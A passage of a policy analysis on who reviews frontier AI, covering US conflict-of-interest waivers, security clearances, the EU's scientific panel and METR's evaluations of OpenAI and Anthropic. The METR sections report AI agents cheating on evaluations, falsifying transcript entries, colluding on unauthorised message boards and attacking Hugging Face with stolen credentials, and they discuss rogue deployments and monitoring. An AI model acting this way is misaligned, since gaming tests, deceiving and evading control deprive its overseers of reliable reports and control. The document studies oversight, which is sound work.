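The White House applied this test to David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee and stayed at his investment firm. In 2025 he received one waiver for AI and another for cryptocurrency. According to the waivers, he and the firm had sold, or were selling, many of their holdings, and what remained was not substantial enough to matter. Journalists later counted hundreds of remaining investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was using the post to enrich himself.

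The finding that a financial interest is "not so substantial" is harder to accept when the official sets policy for an entire industry. Officials who grant waivers usually compare the investment with the person's total wealth, so a very rich person's large holdings in an industry can count as small. By that measure, an engineer with $400,000 in shares and little else has a bigger conflict than an investor with $5 million in AI companies and $200 million elsewhere. The engineer may be more tempted, since she has more to lose. But she could seldom change the value of her shares by testing one model, while a presidential adviser could affect the value of all his AI investments.

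Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, stepped down in 2026. Sacks still sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, which Trump has commissioned to write a report on the risks of AI.

The waivers also seem inconsistent with the removal of Burns. The same White House let an investor with interests across the industry shape AI policy, then dismissed a scientist, reportedly because he used to work for one developer. Under a consistent rule, both men would have had to say what they still owned and which decisions it affected.

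### Clearances

Much AI testing needs no secret information. Testers can measure whether a model writes attack software that works on a simulated network, or use published science to test whether it helps a novice with laboratory methods. CAISI leads only unclassified tests, although it also works with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private company working from public sources. A developer's engineer without a security clearance can't properly check a model's answer about a warhead, because the correct answer is classified, but the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has staff who can.

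Anthropic and the NNSA found a way across this barrier. Starting in 2024, the NNSA's specialists tested Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge in a secure setting. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one, such as one about reactor physics or medical isotopes. The list was safe to share with uncleared staff. Anthropic used it to write artificial conversations, then used those to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In early tests, the classifier sorted about 96% of conversations correctly.

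This worked because the government could turn its secret knowledge into a list that didn't reveal the secrets. But Anthropic has to trust that the right items are on the list, and the NNSA can't fully explain why a particular answer worries it. The method would also be less useful to a review panel, whose members would need to know how serious the danger is to weigh it against other things. An uncleared member would have to take the NNSA's word for that, as an uncleared biologist would have had to take the government's word about the bird flu papers.

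Biology and cybersecurity fall in between. The open literature covers most of the science, but only people with security clearances know what foreign weapons programmes have tried, or which unpublished software flaws the government's own hackers use. Intelligence about foreign thieves also helps a reviewer judge whether a developer's computers are secure.

### Delay and exclusion

An American top secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in 2025, while pretraining a leading model can take a little over 100 days. An expert who applied on the first day of a run would probably still be waiting when it ended. A panel that needs cleared members therefore has to choose them long before the review begins.

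The US government gives security clearances only to citizens, though in rare cases it grants a limited form of access to foreigners with unusual skills. CAISI's citizenship rule also keeps foreigners out of jobs on the unclassified tests that make up the centre's own work. Many leading researchers at American developers were born abroad. Those who haven't become citizens can't join the government team that tests the models they help train, even though CAISI has an office in San Francisco, where some of them work.

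Britain's rules are looser than the American ones for less sensitive jobs and about as strict for the most sensitive. Some technical posts at AISI need no vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. AISI could immediately hire a Canadian researcher from a developer in California for a post without vetting, and she could probably move to more sensitive work after two years in London. She could not expect to join the chemical and biological weapons team until much later. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of one of that team's adverts, limits the job to people who can pass Developed Vetting, which it says largely means UK nationals.

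AISI gets most of the benefit of foreign recruits but accepts that they can't see everything, so the people on its team who know most about frontier models may be unable to read the intelligence that makes some of the results alarming. The alternative is to leave foreign experts out altogether, as CAISI does, and have nobody who knows the model well.

Stein and colleagues count security clearances among the reasons public bodies can see more of a company's sensitive information than auditors the company picks. A company may also prefer to show its secrets to an official who faces prosecution for leaking them. But US federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets even when nothing classified is involved, so a developer gets much of this protection from an uncleared official too.

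Secrecy can also extend to information that doesn't need it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing decisions about model safety as a matter of national security that calls for secrecy, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Some results, such as a working recipe for an attack, have to stay secret, but there is usually no need to hide whether a developer kept its promise to pause.

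### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal work on AI. The announcement came soon after the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement with leading AI companies. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that the Force's four named members are all senior officials with other full-time jobs.

Jay Clayton, who leads it, is Director of National Intelligence. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Andrew Ferguson, also a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's technology chief and was previously chief business officer at Uber. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which launched the Tech Force. He was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz,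 a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

None of the four has trained or tested AI models for a living. The force could get that expertise from CAISI, though the centre has few people to spare. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

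## The European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI

The European Union has appointed 60 outside experts, most of them academics, to advise its regulators on the most capable AI models, whereas the four members of the Super Intelligence Force are all American officials. The EU experts cannot work for an AI company while they serve. Their panel is the closest thing to a standing review body for frontier AI, but it can only advise and warn, not stop a training run.

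### Advice, alerts and evaluations

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for the scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task and include all frontier models. The panel advises the AI Office on which models are dangerous and how to test them. National authorities can also ask for its help.

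The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

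An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, starting when the Office considers the alert complete. The Office can demand information from the developer, have the model evaluated, ask for safety measures, or close the alert without acting. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the rules.

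The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. If this could affect a member's impartiality on another panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

### Who can read the developers' documents

Members can see a developer's confidential documents, but only through a slow procedure. The Commission first appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, and usually two contributors. The rapporteur needs the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, to request documents. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without them and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to accept or refuse, taking trade secrets into account. If it accepts, the Commission asks the developer for the documents. The rapporteur must then explain in writing how the group will protect them, and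 the Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time, which makes it awkward to base an alert on them. Of the 31 members voting for the alert, at least 28 would have to trust three colleagues' account of evidence they had not seen. By contrast, the whole US biosecurity board could read the bird flu papers before it voted.

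Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the EU's rules on classified information. Members remain bound by the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's treaties after they leave the panel. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions but can withhold trade secrets and anything that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is broad, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat that applies it.

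### The selection rules

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) added detail to the regulation's conditions for members.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 60 members, the maximum under the regulation |
| Knowledge | A PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience; professional experience and proven scientific impact in research on AI or its effects; expertise in at least one of eight fields |
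| Nationality | One to three members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply; at least four-fifths of the panel from these 30 countries |
| Term | Two years, renewable |
| Pay | Fees only for leading or contributing to a task that the AI Office requested; travel costs for all |
| Independence | No job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, from application to the end of the term |

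The eight fields include testing models, assessing risk, cyberattacks, securing a developer's computers and measuring computing power, but not training large models. A person could therefore be an expert in all eight without having worked on a frontier run. The pay rule also gives members little reason to act on their own initiative, since they earn no fee for drafting an alert that the AI Office didn't ask for.

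The ban on jobs and contracts with developers covers only current ones. The rules set no cooling-off period before or after service, so a researcher could leave a developer, apply to the panel days later, and return to the developer after serving.

Applicants must still declare past ties. The form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory board seats, and research support to the applicant or their institution over the previous five years. Applicants must also declare patents, the interests of close family, and current investments worth more than €10,000 in one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes.

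A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Commission officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict of interest. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as bans on drafting, voting, or attending certain meetings. A former employee with $3 million in a developer's shares could join the panel if officials thought such restrictions were enough.

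Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The secretariat manages any new conflicts, and the Commission takes them into account when it assigns tasks. The Commission can also dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules and appoint a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The declarations are public, unlike the confidential forms that members of the US biosecurity board usually file, so a journalist or a rival company can check them for omissions.

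### Who got the seats

The call for applications ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) doesn't give the number of applicants, which would have been useful evidence of how many qualified and independent experts exist.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. Because the selection took so long, the panel existed for only the last two months of that year.

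The European Commission publishes the full list of members with their nationalities. By a count of that list, 49 come from the EU, Iceland and Norway, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians, and one person each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

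The nationality rules are based on citizenship, so an Italian professor at Oxford counts as Italian. But they leave at most 12 seats for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China. Many of the people who have trained frontier models come from those four countries.

Most members work in academia, and some know each other well, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its academics are on the panel. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity lists five panel members who belong or used to belong to a single research centre, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

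### Members' ties to developers

Public career histories show that at least five of the panel's 60 members have worked for a large AI developer. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI, Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind, Kamilė Lukošiūtė at Anthropic and Sahar Abdelnabi at Microsoft. This count includes only prominent jobs, not grants or consulting. The number with some financial link to a developer is almost certainly higher, because technology companies fund a good deal of university research on AI.

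The five former employees have little experience of current training runs between them. Brundage worked on policy. Hilton did research on reinforcement learning for language models, which is close to what a reviewer of frontier training needs, but he left OpenAI in 2023. The panel therefore has little recent experience to help it judge whether findings from a small run will hold in a large one. It is much stronger on testing models and on biological and cyberattack risks.

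Some of that strength comes from people at organisations that test models for developers. Hjalmar Wijk has been a researcher at METR, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research. Adam Gleave is the chief executive of FAR AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The independence rule concerns a member's own job or contract with an AI company, not agreements signed by their employer, so it doesn't clearly cover these organisations' dependence on developers for access.

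METR also has a tie to the regulator. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the Commission hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help officials spot signs that developers could lose control of their models. A panel opinion on testing methods could bring such organisations more work.

The Commission was still right to appoint these people. Without them, the panel would lack many of its members who have tested unreleased frontier models, and METR's knowledge of a developer is most useful when the panel is discussing that developer. But when the panel judges an evaluator's client, members from that evaluator should answer their colleagues' questions and then stand aside. The Commission can already impose this kind of restriction.

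### How much the panel depends on the AI Office

The panel is more independent of the developers than of the regulator it advises. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's research service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them before the panel can adopt them. The Office also decides whether members may see documents and what happens to their alerts. An official who didn't want to confront a developer could slow the panel down at several points.

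In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the most important thing was to speed up the creation of Europe's own base models, so that Europe doesn't depend on Chinese and American ones. The Commission, which receives warnings about European models, would therefore also want those models to succeed.

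Article 68 offers some protection by forbidding members to take instructions from anyone when they carry out their tasks, and members can prepare an alert without waiting for a request. Most also have employers outside the Commission, so losing a seat would do them little harm. Alessandro Abate of Oxford may be an exception. He is a panel member who became Lead Scientific Adviser as enforcement began, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If he advises the AI Office in that role, he would help it respond to alerts he could also vote on.

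### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped their developers' control. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor how models reason, and the prospect of self-improving AI systems. The meeting came about three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is slow for a body whose main power is to issue warnings.

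Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. This is a good use of the panel because specialists know which questions are hard to evade, but the regulation gives members no automatic right to read the answers.

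The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. It discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's report of the meeting mentions no qualified alert, so the panel's most important power appears untested.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers and the evaluators they hire still do most of the testing. The AI Office could not take over all of it, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

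The EU's rule on outside testers is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

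Signatories to the Code promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models with systemic risk, as Charnock and colleagues note. These tests are in addition to the developer's own. Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if it can show that the new model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. It can also go ahead without outside testers if it looked for them early and found nobody suitable. The Code suggests, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but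 it may still release the model.

The exception for a failed search is reasonable in principle, since a rule that nobody can meet would stop every release. But the developer writes the call for evaluators, sets the security requirements and judges the applicants. A small university team might know more than anyone about how a model could help someone make a virus, yet be rejected because it has no secure computers. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing could set requirements that few evaluators can meet.

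The AI Office can challenge a search that looks half-hearted. Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent developers guidelines on external evaluation. The guidelines would help most if they told developers how much time and access to give evaluators, because a qualified evaluator may well turn down a job that allows only five days with a model.

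## METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, is one of the evaluators that the European Commission has hired. It takes no payment from the companies it reviews. Since 2023 it has negotiated with developers over how much time and access it gets, and its terms have improved, though unevenly. In November 2026 it published its own conclusions about some of Anthropic's most sensitive research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

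### Staff, donors and free credits

METR lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. Its staff include Tom Cunningham, who previously worked at OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In an online discussion, a METR staff member estimated that only two or three colleagues had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before METR hired them. A critic replied that about half the people listed had been involved in the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, since people often spend years on short projects in the field without a full-time post.

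If so, METR has already turned capable people from nearby fields into evaluators, which is part of what a review panel would need to do. But neither estimate covers experience of frontier training. METR staff have argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information limits outside review more than METR's own capacity does.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme based at the conference organisation TED. Longterm Wiki's *METR*, a secondary source, puts the grant at $17 million. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from its contract with the EU's AI Office.

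METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. The rule, as described on its website, doesn't mention investors or former employees who still hold shares. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry create substantial ties between them.

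METR accepts free model access and computing credits from developers. The credits don't pay salaries, so METR would survive without them, but it could not do much of its work. The table compares the terms of its main engagements, none of which it charged for.

| Engagement | What METR got | Who controlled the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early versions of the models | The developers, under NDAs |
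| Posting at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person inside the company for three weeks | Some findings first appeared in METR's May report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The best internal models of four developers, and internal information | METR, but developers could redact or withdraw |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
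| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Three people at OpenAI for six days | METR, but OpenAI could redact |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact |

### "Informal pilots" in 2023

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In March 2023 it published its first work with developers, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It left the center and took its present name late that year. When people began to describe it as an auditor, METR published a correction saying that it had not audited either model and that the tests were "informal pilots" or research collaborations.

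One reason was that METR's NDAs gave it neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Another was that nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed to test GPT-4 properly. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and it had no access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities METR was measuring. OpenAI acknowledged both limits at the time.

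The correction is credible because METR gave up a flattering description of itself. It said it wanted to develop the science of testing and would be happy for governments or other organisations to do the auditing.

METR lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. It worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on 12 of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can test a model this way once it is public, but they need the developer's permission to test it before release.

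### Three weeks at Anthropic and a report on four developers

According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 and found weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Someone at Anthropic suggested the exercise. Since one outsider found useful results in that time, a small panel could learn a lot from a single skilled tester with enough access.

METR also ran a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers), and described how it used and monitored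 AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

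The terms had two serious weaknesses, which METR itself described. Any company could leave without METR telling the public, provided it had not yet approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth developer took part and left after seeing its private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

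METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. One reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which most careful writers would do anyway. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. This omission matters more, because a panel that reviews several developers would want to know which has the weakest safeguards.

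But METR can be blunt in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, wording and framing.

METR had less freedom over the evidence it used in such reviews. For one review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm in writing certain assumptions that the company's argument depended on, but it could not publish the answers. For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR had an unredacted copy of the report and could comment on what Anthropic withheld from the public version.

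### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol review

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a standard NDA. METR stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. This gave METR less independence than it had with its May report, which the companies could not veto.

OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, another version without the usual safeguards, the raw chains of thought, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the May exercise. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

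| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and relied heavily on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

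METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the approval process would check only for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the process, and the published post includes the unflattering finding on cheating. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the review as formal oversight.

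METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and told METR about it. METR reasoned that if the company could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that nobody could confirm this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

About two weeks after the post appeared, OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack on Hugging Face, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. METR had based its reassurance on incidents that OpenAI knew about and chose to share, and a reviewer in that position can't tell what the company has missed.

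### Two days at OpenAI that became six

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the attack on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both METR staff, and Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and on contract to METR. Wijk also sits on the EU's scientific panel. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they worked there for a total of six days before publishing on 26 August.

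The extra days let the reviewers see more transcripts and correct a mistake. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. On that visit they also learned that a word that appeared all over the board, which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

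They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark a security test that many of them could not pass honestly.

The reviewers estimated that they had well over 95% of the relevant board activity and a little over 90% of what the agents did there. For the first estimate, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more convincing falsifications that they had missed.

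OpenAI also limited what the review covered. It set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after that. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the security test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It left out OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

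The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's reviewers could do neither at OpenAI. The company had blocked access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They did question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

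### What OpenAI removed and what the reviewers softened

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the reviewers paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The reviewers stated that, apart from the removals they had marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

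The reviewers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they said they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" while they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but that they stood by their substantive claims.

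Such a frank account of reviewers' dependence on access is rare, but readers still can't tell which sentences the reviewers softened. In October, Reuters drew attention to the footnote and to the late arrival of the fuller transcripts. One critic online blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted AI investigators to have the same kind of access as air crash investigators.

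The factual findings are more trustworthy than the tone because the reviewers worked from raw transcripts, reported figures that embarrassed OpenAI, and explained how they had checked them.

### AI agents as the reviewers' assistants

There was too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts, assuming 250 words a minute, three words for every four tokens and 2,000 working hours a year. The reviewers therefore used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts, counted events and chose passages for people to inspect.

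The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read. They also made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers thought a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

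The summarising agents could also be too sympathetic to the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second agent to look again, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, because other agents on the board had approved it.

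The reviewers' main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the company they were reviewing and was itself under investigation as one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

A model from another developer would have had no such history, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers might be a better compromise. It would probably be worse at the analysis, but it could recheck a sample of the first model's work.

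Using AI agents reduced the number of people needed to read the records, but made those people's judgement more important because they had to decide which of a thousand pages to distrust. It was also expensive, using about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days, or roughly $22,000 per reviewer per day. OpenAI raised the reviewers' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit, and let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had blocked some of their work. A panel doing this without the developer's help would need a large computing budget.

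### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic's research

In its longest engagement, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, because a sharp acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone was ready for them. According to its report, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR had access to figures on pretraining, RL and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts, and it interviewed staff.

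According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models included three unreleased ones that had finished training between July and October. METR therefore saw evidence from frontier training runs within weeks of their completion, which is close to what a review panel would need.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

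METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, instead of twice that pace.

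In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. It also warned that the index might exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow.

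METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Its expert team had eleven weeks and unusually good access, and was still revising its views on this central question near the end. A panel would have to decide about a training run in much less time.

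### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information but could not change METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the results depended on the redacted information. It reported that both were true and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

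Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets. He said it could also help other developers speed up, which would make the risks worse.

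The second reason is a good one, but it could justify hiding almost anything that matters in a review of frontier training. A review panel could partly solve the problem by reading the unredacted report under an NDA and telling the public whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Access is also limited within METR, which describes six levels of confidentiality and withholds information at the most restricted level from most of its staff (METR, 2026). This protects developers' secrets but means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake.

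Many readers believed the report anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about the prospect of self-improving AI, thezvi found the result unsurprising but noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes the report more convincing, since the reviewers changed their minds after seeing the evidence. Cotra went further than her colleagues' report, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

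McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this is weaker support than it sounds because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before may attract investors, even if it alarms safety researchers.

### Job talks during the assessment

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures in the report. On a checklist that evaluators use to show their independence, METR accurately answered "No" to whether anyone on the team was also working for the developer, but the question did not cover job talks.

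METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain. Readers know from its disclosure that the tie existed, but they can't work out from a heavily redacted report which judgements the evaluator influenced, so disclosure is a much weaker protection than recusal. An inspector at the US audit regulator would have had to stand aside from work on a firm while negotiating to join it. A nuclear inspector who took part in a matter that affected a prospective employer's finances could have committed a crime.

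The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Someone who wanted to work at Anthropic might have accepted redactions too easily or hesitated to call its research dangerous. The alarming published conclusion makes the second possibility less likely, although other team members also shaped that conclusion.

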